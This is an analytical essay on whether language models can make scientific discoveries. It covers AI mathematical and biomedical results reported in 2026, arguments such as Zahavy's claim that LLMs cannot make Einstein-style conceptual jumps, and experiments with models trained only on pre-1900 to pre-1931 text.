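| Result in 2026 | What people contributed | Amount of search | Check | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Published mathematics | Unclear | Mathematicians | Known ideas with small new abstractions |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | A suggestion of the problem | Unclear | Mathematicians | A counterexample |
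| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | The general approach | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Computer | A human approach, carried through by AI |
| OpenAI's release (October) | A list of about 4,000 problems | Mostly one agent for about three hours | Lean for 42% of results | Varies |
| Matrix multiplication (October and November) | Decades of earlier methods | Unclear | Lean and outside researchers | Unclear |
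| Minimum spanning trees (November) | Checking and simplifying | Unclear | The authors | Credited to AI |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | More than a year of expert work | Heavy use of AI | Computer | Joint |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Two ideas to combine and the right setting | Months of guided work | Lean and independent programs | A new combination of old tools |

The human contribution varies a lot, and it doesn't get smaller as the problems get harder. An expert guided the work on the most famous result throughout, while many of the less famous ones came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing power, but guessed that both contributed.

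Persiflage suggests that Alpöge "discovered" the proof in a literal sense, like someone finding the book that contains it in a library of every possible book. After a reader objected that this made it sound as if Alpöge had done nothing, Persiflage agreed and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement. The comparison also undersells Claude, because nearly all the books in such a library are gibberish and finding the right one is the whole problem.

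Mathematicians have not agreed on who should be named as the author when AI solves a problem. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June, states that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs its papers with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and the share that use it is probably much higher.

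David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, points out in the same column that an author used to be someone who had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. That no longer has to be one person. For the spanning tree paper, a model had the main ideas and three people took responsibility for them. To find out what LLMs can do, we only need to know who had the idea. Crediting only people may be a good rule for journals, but it doesn't show that people had the ideas.

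### Results from the laboratory

RAND's commentary described a model that predicts an important new phenomenon, which a laboratory then confirms. AI has not yet solved a problem outside mathematics comparable to the Riemann hypothesis, but several AI systems have proposed treatments that passed a first test. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such systems can now do work that only scientists used to do, and that a person's role can shrink to setting the goal, writing the prompt and supervising.

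One of Jedlička's examples is Robin, a group of LLM agents from the research organisation FutureHouse. Its developers, Ghareeb and colleagues, asked it for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris, and proposed ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. People carried out the experiments and Robin analysed the data. The drug worked in cells in a dish, but much more evidence would be needed to show that it helps patients.

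*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan et al., 2025) tested drugs against three kinds of target that Google's AI co-scientist had proposed for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Drugs for two of the three reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue.

In October 2025 Google and Yale University announced a prediction by C2S-Scale, a language model they had trained further on data about individual cells. The researchers used it to search for a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this. In a laboratory test on human cells, silmitasertib with a low dose of interferon increased the relevant marker by about 50%, but the drug alone did not have this effect.

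The drug candidate that has gone furthest owes more to specialised AI than to LLMs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design the molecule, rentosertib. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

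Some of these results will probably fail to hold up, like Swanson's fish oil, which also did well at first. Robin, the co-scientist and C2S-Scale also resemble Swanson's work in proposing new uses for existing drugs. That makes them useful examples of combining, though people chose the disease.

### Which versions of the ceiling claim are now false

In 2023 Patel asked for a single new connection that had led to a discovery. The mathematical results of 2026 include many, so systems built on LLMs can make discoveries. They can also solve problems that people had seriously tried to solve. The lower bound for matrix multiplication and the many general proofs in OpenAI's October release show that these systems can do more than try candidates until one gets a high score.

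Khanna, Putterman and Song say that an LLM had the main idea of their paper, and Alpöge says something close to that about the later stages of the Riemann proof. This makes it hard to defend the claim that LLMs can only help with details. It has also become hard to defend the claim that LLMs can't connect distant areas, because the Riemann proof connects a great deal of number theory. However, Alpöge pointed Claude towards the combination, and all of it lies within mathematics.

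The models that made these discoveries relied on far more than pretraining, so a model that has only learned to predict text might still be unable to make them. The discoveries also don't show that AI can invent a concept that reorganises a field, or make discoveries where nobody can check the answer for years.

AI's solution of the Riemann hypothesis makes it unlikely that AI companies simply got lucky with a few famous problems that suited their systems. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that before November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the easier famous problems, but that people had for decades named this one in advance as a warning sign. Almost nobody expected a solution so soon. A week before the announcement, the typical forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and Williams recalls that Tao had recently speculated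 about 2050.

### The sceptics' reply

People chose these problems, and exact checks were available. Sceptics can accept the results and still raise both points as objections, but the two are not equally strong.

Choosing the Riemann hypothesis, or any other famous problem, took no insight in 2026, since every mathematician already knew that it mattered. For the October release, people didn't have to guess which problems were within reach, because OpenAI could try 4,000 and see which ones were solved. Human mathematicians also build careers on questions that somebody else asked. Andrew Wiles, for example, gets full credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, although he didn't pose it. So AI deserves no less credit for solving problems that people chose. But the results are no evidence about whether AI can find good questions, which is a separate ability.

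The point about checks is more serious. Blind guessing would never have produced these proofs for a checker to approve, and AI produced some results without a formal checker, including the spanning tree algorithm and the 58% of the October results that had no complete Lean proof. But checkers probably also mattered during training, since reinforcement learning can use an endless supply of mathematics problems whose answers a program can score. A model trained this way may reason well about mathematics even with no checker running, but be much worse in fields where such training was impossible.

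Williams takes this possibility seriously and suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the limit would depend on the available ways to check answers rather than on the architecture, and better laboratories, simulators and scoring methods would push it back. That seems more like an engineering problem than a structural limit, though it could be a large and expensive one. The modest results in medicine fit this view, but they would also be expected if AI were just as good at biology, because a drug proposed in 2025 could hardly have finished its trials by the end of 2026.

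Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. By this definition, 17 million lines of code that nobody can follow are not a proof. The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Persiflage disagrees, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash.

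De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want understanding and that a certificate doesn't provide it. RAND's standard also requires an idea that others can build on, and the Riemann proof doesn't yet meet it. But De Toffoli and Duede's definition doesn't make the result less true or less new. The definition also doesn't apply to every case, since experts have unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof, and the spanning tree paper includes its human authors' own simplification of the AI's argument. Persiflage thinks "the work on RH can begin" now that everyone can try to read the Riemann proof.

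## The argument that language models cannot invent new concepts

The famous problems that AI solved in 2026 could all be stated using existing concepts. A sceptic can accept the solutions and still doubt that an LLM could have invented those concepts. Concepts such as the gene, the electromagnetic field and curved spacetime let scientists ask questions that nobody could have stated before.

The best-known argument that LLMs can't invent such concepts comes from Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper released in January and presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaProof, so he is not sceptical about AI in general. He asks whether an AI that knew what Einstein knew could have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. His argument that current LLMs could not runs as follows:

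1. Einstein, in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, described discovery as a cycle. An intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms, logic leads from the axioms to predictions, and scientists compare the predictions with experience.
2. Reasoning comes in three kinds: deduction, induction and abduction. LLMs are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction.
3. Einstein could not have deduced his axioms, because axioms are what deduction starts from.
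4. He could not have reached them by induction either, because almost no data contradicted Newton.
5. So he used abduction, and he did it by imagining a physical experience.
6. LLMs have only text and no physical experience, so they can't make the jump. They would need a simulated world in which they can act.

### Three kinds of inference

The three kinds come from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated them with a bag of beans.

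- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
- **Induction** goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans are from this bag and they are white, so probably all the beans in the bag are white.
- **Abduction** goes from a rule and a result to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and the beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from this bag.

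Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. The guess about the beans on the table involves no new concept, since everyone already knows what a bag is. LLMs make guesses of this kind all the time. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that LLMs can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. But he thinks they can't perform "manipulative abduction", a term he takes from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani.

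Zahavy uses this term for both a method and a result. The method is thinking by doing, which includes imagining how an action would play out. The result is an explanation that nobody has put into words before. His argument works only if no other method can produce such an explanation, and one famous case can't establish that.

### What Einstein had to go on

Zahavy's history starts in 1907, two years after Einstein published special relativity, which covers only observers who move at constant speed in a straight line. Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. This suggested the equivalence principle, which says that over a small region, nobody can tell gravity from acceleration. In 1912 he saw that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and asked the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for help. They found nearly the right equations but rejected them, because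 they wrongly thought that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. It took Einstein two more years to find the mistake. He published the final equations on 25 November 1915:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik.

The left side describes how spacetime curves. T_ik describes the matter and energy present, and κ is a constant that sets how strongly they curve spacetime.

Newton's law of gravity was extremely accurate, and the only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which rotates about 43 arcseconds (roughly one eightieth of a degree) more per century than the law predicts. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy concludes that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and so no reason to rebuild physics.

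Zahavy is right that Einstein did not get the equivalence principle from Mercury's orbit. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) agrees that he started from abstract principles instead. But Zahavy goes too far when he adds that the anomaly "was not considered important enough", because Einstein used it to test his theories. In December 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit with a relativistic theory of gravity. In 1913 he and Michele Besso worked out what the draft theory predicted for Mercury and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. In November 1915 his new equations gave the correct figure, which was his first strong evidence that they were right.

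There was also a much bigger problem than Mercury, and it required no measurements. Newton's theory determines the gravitational potential φ from the density of matter ρ by

∇²φ = 4πGρ,

where G is a constant. Time does not appear in this equation. If the Sun suddenly moved, its pull on the Earth would change at that same instant, although sunlight takes eight minutes to arrive. Special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light, so after 1905 the two theories could not both be right. Henri Poincaré, Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström all noticed this and tried to repair Newton's law.

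Zahavy accepts that a conflict between two theories motivated Einstein, and that an AI could find such a conflict in the literature much as it finds a bug in a program. This weakens his point about the missing error, because a contradiction between theories is also an error, and a program can search for theories that remove it.

### Searching without new data

A search that can't rely on data can still use consistency and simplicity. Zahavy discusses one way to measure simplicity, minimum description length, which prefers the theory T that makes

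L(T) + L(D | T)

as small as possible. L(T) is the number of bits needed to write down the theory, and L(D | T) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already knows the theory.

Newton's physics contains a coincidence that this measure can detect. A body's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Nothing in Newton's theory makes them equal, but experiments had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion. A theory that treats them as unrelated needs about 30 bits (log₂ of a billion) to record this agreement for each material, while a theory in which they are the same thing needs none. However, a Newtonian can add the rule that the two masses are equal, which takes only a few bits. Simplicity was therefore a reason for physicists to be curious about the coincidence, but they could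 accommodate it without adopting curved spacetime.

Zahavy's own objection is that theories often look simple only afterwards. The route to general relativity was full of complicated wrong equations, and a system that values short descriptions might have preferred to explain Mercury's orbit by adding another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers did the same, with good reason, because this method had led them to Neptune in 1846. Anyone who has to choose between theories faces this problem, not just LLMs.

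The claim that nobody can deduce axioms is also weaker than it sounds, because an axiom of one theory can be a theorem of another. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) report a reply to Zahavy in which Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and assumed that a certain type of massless particle carries gravity. His derivation shows that the equations can be reached without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. But quantum field theory did not exist in 1907, and Feynman knew the answer he was looking for.

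A system can also guess axioms and then test them. Zahavy lists seven principles that Einstein wanted his theory to satisfy, and suggests that an AI could find faulty assumptions by trying different subsets. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven principles from 20 candidates, and about 16 billion ways to choose them from 100. Computers can test that many sets if each test is quick, but Einstein needed years to work out the consequences of one set. The search also requires that the right principle be among the candidates.

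Consistency doesn't narrow the options to a single theory either. Nordström's theory is consistent with special relativity and simpler than Einstein's, but it gets Mercury's orbit wrong and incorrectly predicts that gravity doesn't bend light. A search guided by consistency and simplicity would probably have found Nordström's theory first and needed data to reject it. The shortage of data in 1907 therefore made the search harder but not impossible.

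### Whether the jump needs a body

In Zahavy's account, Einstein made the jump by imagining a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor moves up to meet them, so they seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. Einstein concluded that this effect, which feels just like gravity, was gravity. Zahavy also quotes Einstein as saying that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking.

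This may well be how Einstein did it. But one can get a long way towards the same idea with algebra. Newton's equation for a falling body near the ground is

m_i · d²x/dt² = m_g · g,

where x is the distance the body has fallen, m_i and m_g are its inertial and gravitational masses, and g is the strength of gravity. Now measure distances from an elevator whose cable has snapped. The elevator has fallen ½gt² after time t, so the body's position relative to it is y = x − ½gt², and the equation becomes

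m_i · d²y/dt² = (m_g − m_i) · g.

If the two masses are equal, the right side is zero and everything in the elevator floats. The change of coordinates has removed gravity from the equation for every body at once. A program that searches for coordinates that simplify equations could find this without having felt anything.

The algebra covers only falling bodies. Einstein went further and assumed that no experiment, including experiments with light, could distinguish gravity from acceleration. This led him to predict that gravity bends light and slows clocks. The generalisation was probably the real conceptual leap, and it's not clear how bodily experience could have supported it, because nobody has felt light bend.

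Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a case of invention that involved no physical experience. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a new constant. The example counts against the need for a body, but Balani and Panda are wrong to say that Planck had no dataset to compress. He found his radiation formula by fitting new measurements and introduced the packets afterwards to explain it. Shalyt and colleagues likewise describe the early formula as a fit to data.

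Balani and Panda think LLMs lack something deeper than a body. They argue that people abandon a theory when the penalty for keeping it becomes too great, and that a transformer with fixed weights, however large, faces no physical penalty for being wrong. They cite tests in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while the spread of the model's output probabilities hardly changed. This may show that the model doesn't detect its own mistakes. But it's hard to see why the penalty has to be physical. Planck's classical theory did him no physical harm, and one line of code can make an agent system reject a theory that predicts infinite energy.

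### Images, video and simulators

Zahavy's argument about experience applies to text-only models. Many leading models now take images as well, but he would not consider that, or even training on video, enough. He thinks Google's video generator Veo shows apples falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos. He has more hope for models like Google's Genie, which generates a world that the user can act in, so an AI could cut the elevator cable and see what happens.

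LLMs can already do something similar with tools. An agent system can write a short physics simulation, put a box in it, accelerate the box and compare the results with gravity. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes training LLMs to call a video module when a thought experiment would help and to inspect the output. If simulated experience is what LLMs lack, then by Zahavy's own account developers can supply it by connecting an LLM to a simulator. The gap is then an engineering problem, although he calls LLMs "structurally incapable" of the jump.

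His earlier argument also counts against his remedy. He says that a system trained to reduce prediction error did not need to go beyond Newton to do so. If so, the same is true of every neural network trained that way, including one trained on video, because falling objects in ordinary video obey Newton's laws almost perfectly. The ability to act in the simulation helps only if something already leads the system to try an unusual experiment.

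A model trained on physical data may not learn physical concepts. In the essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta describes a model that researchers trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, but it did so with a patchwork of statistical rules and formed no representation of gravity. Zahavy cites the same line of research to argue against learning from data alone, but it is at least as much a reason for caution about world models.

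### Tests of the jump

Some researchers have tried to test abduction directly. Balani and Panda describe a benchmark by Sun and Saparov in which LLMs have to propose the simplest hypothesis that explains some observations in an invented world. The models did reasonably well in simple worlds but much worse in more complex ones. *LLMs Can See the Smoke* (2026) reports a similar result for a task in which models have to infer hidden changes from the discrepancies those changes cause. When several changes interacted, the models often found only some of them. Both results suggest that LLMs are unreliable at ordinary abduction, but a score that falls gradually with difficulty looks more like a sign that they do it poorly than that they lack a mechanism for it.

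The most careful test of the jump itself comes from Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. They gave models incomplete tables that have an obvious default completion, then added constraints that rule the default out. Their smallest example works like this:

1. An arrow leads from a single starting point into a hidden set, and another leads from the hidden set to a single endpoint. The obvious guess is that the hidden set has one element.
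2. The constraints say that some operation moves at least one element of the hidden set, that doing it twice puts everything back, and that it leaves alone the element which the first arrow reaches. The set has at most three elements.
3. The operation must therefore swap two elements and leave a third where it is, so the hidden set has exactly three.

Three of the leading models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. All fourteen models together gave about 13,300 answers under the constraints, and only one was the default. Guessing could not explain these results, since a random answer in the hardest set-up had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct.

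So LLMs can drop a default assumption and introduce elements that appear nowhere in the data. But as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the test gives the models the constraints and the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself that the equivalence of gravity and acceleration was a constraint worth imposing. The test is closer to the work Einstein and Grossmann did from 1912 onwards than to Einstein's idea of 1907.

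### New language from a community

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent 45 years studying gravitational-wave physicists, makes a different objection in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, an essay published shortly after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. He says that computers make discoveries in closed spaces, which are areas such as chess, mathematics and protein folding where people already agree on what the objects and the rules are. In the 1980s people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. But somebody had given it clean data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what counted as data.

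Collins thinks such decisions belong to groups. In his view, intelligence is like the English language in that it exists in a society and no individual controls it, although people treat it as something in the brain. Scientists at the frontier have to find words for problems nobody foresaw, and those words get their meaning from how a community uses them. On this view, an AI that doesn't take part in the community can't find such words.

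*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example of how much scientific knowledge goes unwritten. When a type of gas laser was new, many scientists tried to build one from circuit diagrams. They put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and the laser didn't work. Groups with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. Newcomers who had spent time with such a group copied the arrangement, often without knowing why it mattered. The explanation appeared in print only later: a long wire has too much inductance, which means it resists sudden changes in current.

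An LLM that had read every paper at the time would have failed, as did the people working from diagrams. Collins and Thorne add that a truly new idea starts with no written discussion, so the statistics of text make it improbable. They also think that LLMs seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more solutions or correct the models by hand. When ChatGPT fails a trick version of a famous puzzle and solves it a year or so later, this may be because people have discussed the trick online.

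This last claim is hard to maintain for mathematics after 2026, since nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to read. Collins can reply that mathematics is a closed space. He can reply similarly about the molecular-biology discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September, which MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) credits to a system of 950 Claude agents. Collins calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science, because its experts no longer disagree about what exists and only have to explore more of it. His argument implies fairly clearly that AI will keep failing where experts still argue about what counts as a result.

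The objection applies to any system outside a scientific community. Even a robot with a body and perfect eyesight would fail if nobody talked to it. By the same reasoning, a language model could succeed if it joined the community's conversations. Collins and Thorne say this is becoming possible as models learn to handle speech, though a model would also need something like an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. They count emails and text messages between colleagues as part of the conversation, and a laboratory could give an agent access to these today. So this too looks like an engineering gap, or perhaps a social one.

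Collins's argument also conflates inventing a concept with getting others to accept it. Gregor Mendel published his theory of inherited factors in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored it until 1900. Mendel had studied physics and botany in Vienna, so he was not isolated from science, but his case suggests that a community may accept a concept long after someone invents it.

Machines can already invent language in a literal sense. Shalyt and colleagues mention experiments in which AI agents that had to cooperate drifted from ordinary language towards their own codes, but nobody has shown that these codes contain scientific concepts that people lack.

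### From equations to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues, a group of physicists, think there is no fundamental limit on AI's creativity, and they cite the disproofs of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures as evidence. But they point out that AI's best-known contributions to physics have come in the opposite order from people's. People began by predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did with eclipses, then found laws such as Kepler's, and finally theories based on principles, such as Newton's and Einstein's. AI began with programs such as BACON, which looked for explicit equations in data. Its biggest recent successes, AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict very well but don't provide a theory.

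They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| What is new | Examples from people | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A solution, prediction or device | Transistors | Protein structures, weather forecasts |
| An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| A principle or mathematical language | Calculus, general relativity | None |

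The empty cell is the important part of their evidence. The supposed trend is less convincing, because they chose the most visible successes and did not count the systems of each kind. Their own examples include formulas for particle scattering that physicists found with the help of LLMs in 2026, well after AlphaFold. They also say that the trend reflects what people have chosen to build, so it is not evidence about what any architecture can do. Entries in the last row are rare even for people. Physicists have had LLMs capable of serious theoretical work for perhaps two years, and most two-year periods in the history of physics produced nothing comparable to calculus.

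Several of their remedies would give AI a way to test principles before there is any data:

- **Theory sandboxes** would connect LLMs to the algebra software that physicists use. A model could propose a symmetry or a new field, and the software would work out whether the resulting theory makes sense.
- **A reversed proof assistant** would treat axioms as temporary. Unlike Lean, which keeps its axioms fixed, the new system would propose axioms, deduce predictions, compare them with data and with known constraints, and change the axioms when it found a contradiction.
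- **Artificial worlds** with hidden laws would show whether a model can find a simple theory when one certainly exists.
- **Persistence** would be part of the training. Models learn to move towards the consensus, but a revolutionary idea looks wrong from within the consensus, and its author may have to stick with it for ten years.

They also support world models, but want them trained on many kinds of physical measurement at once, hoping this will force the models to find principles that the different kinds share.

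The reversed proof assistant addresses Zahavy's point about the missing error, because contradictions would replace prediction errors. It would still need a way to choose among the many consistent theories, as Nordström's example shows. Particle physics may be a good field in which to try this, because, as *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) notes, theorists can generate artificial data under whatever assumptions they like. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of invented universes whose laws are known, and reward it for finding those laws. This might not work outside physics, since Shalyt and colleagues warn that parts of chemistry and biology may have no simple theory to find, in which case accurate prediction is the best anyone can do.

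### New concepts from old ones

Perhaps the strongest reply to all these arguments is that new concepts are combinations of old ones that are far apart. Darwin took competition for scarce resources from Thomas Malthus's economics and slow change over vast periods from Charles Lyell's geology. Curved spacetime combines gravity with a geometry that Bernhard Riemann worked out in the 1850s. Balani and Panda report Farmer's suggestion that the equivalence principle may be an "identity abduction", in which someone recognises that two separately developed ideas are the same. On this view, Boden's combining and transforming differ only in how far apart the ideas are, and a system that combines ideas widely enough will eventually transform something.

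New concepts can be explained in existing words, which weakens the argument that language models cannot invent them. For example, a textbook can introduce negative numbers to people who have never heard of them by asking for a number that gives zero when three is added to it. Any written explanation of a concept is a sequence of existing words, so an LLM could write it.

But an LLM can in principle write any text, so the reply is informative only if it includes an account of which combinations a system is likely to reach. Mullainathan commented on the unit distance result that the model combined mathematical literature, whereas Einstein's idea seemed to come from elsewhere. This amounts to a claim that some combinations are still out of reach.

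Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, a statistician who found in the 1840s that cholera killed more Londoners in low-lying districts and blamed bad air that collected there. In fact, those districts were near the polluted Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths very well, but it could not have found a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded one. The same limit applies to any neural network that learns to predict a fixed set of variables. It applies less to an agent that can ask for different data. The London doctor John Snow, for example, worked out that water carried the disease by finding out which company supplied each house, without using a microscope or knowing what the microbe was.

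Some evidence suggests that neural networks form useful abstractions of their own. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and it made strong moves that contradicted what human players had long believed. Since it had no human games to copy, it must have formed its own ways of judging a position. LLMs have done something similar in mathematics. When Claude found its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, nobody could see why it worked. Shalyt and colleagues report that people have since analysed it, explained it in geometric terms and generalised it.

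An older program shows why such cases call for caution. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician seemed to invent the concept of a prime number, but Djajadikerta explains that many of its concepts were already implicit in how it represented mathematics. An LLM's training text contains far more implicit concepts than Lenat's program did. In the Jacobian case, Claude supplied an example, but the concept that explains it came from people. Clearer evidence of invention would be a definition that first appeared in an AI's work and that specialists then used to prove other things. The Riemann proof may contain one, but somebody would have to find it among 17 million lines of code.

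## Tests of whether models can rediscover known theories

We don't have to wait for AI to invent a new concept, because we can test whether it reinvents an old one. Hassabis's Einstein Test would do this by training a model only on text from before general relativity. He has described it only in a sentence or two at a time. In May 2026 five academics published a detailed version for any breakthrough that changed how people understand nature, such as evolution or quantum mechanics. It works like this:

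1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a past breakthrough, so the developers can't prepare for it.
3. The committee collects everything people knew before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system can train on this material and consult it during the test.
4. The testers tell the system which problems puzzled scientists at the time, without pointing out facts whose importance became clear only afterwards.
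5. A team of experts acts as research assistants. The system can ask for the result of any experiment that people of the time had done or could have done.
6. The system passes only if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. It fails if it gives up or insists on a wrong answer.

Neutral guidance is hard to give. For example, the designers suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Special relativity predicted this effect before anyone measured it in 1938, so a tester who mentions it gives away part of the answer.

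Einstein himself might have failed under the rule about wrong answers, since he defended his mistaken draft theory of 1913 for about two years.

Formal equivalence is too weak a requirement for special relativity. By 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the theory's central equations, but he thought they described how an invisible ether affects moving objects. Einstein kept the equations but dropped the ether. A system trained on everything written up to 1905 could meet this requirement by reproducing Lorentz's equations, without arriving at Einstein's idea.

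The designers leave several decisions to future experts, including how much time and computing power to allow and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. They also expect it to be very difficult to keep later information out of the training text.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers train new models from scratch on old text because they can't rely on telling a current model to ignore everything it knows from after 1911, though that would be much easier. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) explain in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly relevant to the answer.

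Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tested whether a model could rediscover known theories in a project called Machina Mirabilis. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. 张 reports that Hla wanted it to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The prompts described phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

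The model usually failed, imitating the way old books discuss physics without working out how the phenomena were related. Occasionally it wrote something intriguing. For example, when asked about the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which sounds like Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta.

The resemblance is probably weaker than it seems. Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, and many books from before 1900 mention this. Einstein's new claim was that the energy of each quantum depends on the light's frequency ν, so that

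maximum energy of an ejected electron = hν − W,

where h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. It follows that brighter light of the same colour ejects more electrons but not faster ones. A remark about independent pulses doesn't contain this prediction or anything else that an experimenter could check.

Another reason a good answer about gravity would have been hard to interpret is that the elevator thought experiment already contains most of what Zahavy calls the jump. A model that reads about it in the prompt only has to draw the conclusion.

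### What a small model's failure shows

Two larger models of this kind also appeared in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913. Talkie's training text stops at the end of 1930, because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) called it the largest such model they knew of.

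Luo and colleagues tested all three models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
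| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | Trillions | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the hard questions. Nobody should expect such a model to invent relativity, so its failure is almost no evidence about what language models in general can do. It also did poorly on the history of its own period, giving both the right year and another correct detail for only 5.6% of the pre-1900 events Luo and colleagues asked about.

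The modern wording of the tests explains some of GPT-1900's weakness. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s. GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54% but was still much higher.

A bigger problem is that little old text exists. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie was trained on. Old text also contains errors, because software has to read it from scans of printed pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%.

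To see how much the old text matters, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computing as Talkie. The modern model did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic.

Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than the ones that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026. The text is also mostly in English, although Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German. TypewriterLM's only source devoted to science, a collection of Royal Society papers, makes up just 0.13% of its training text, though the books it was trained on cover science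 too.

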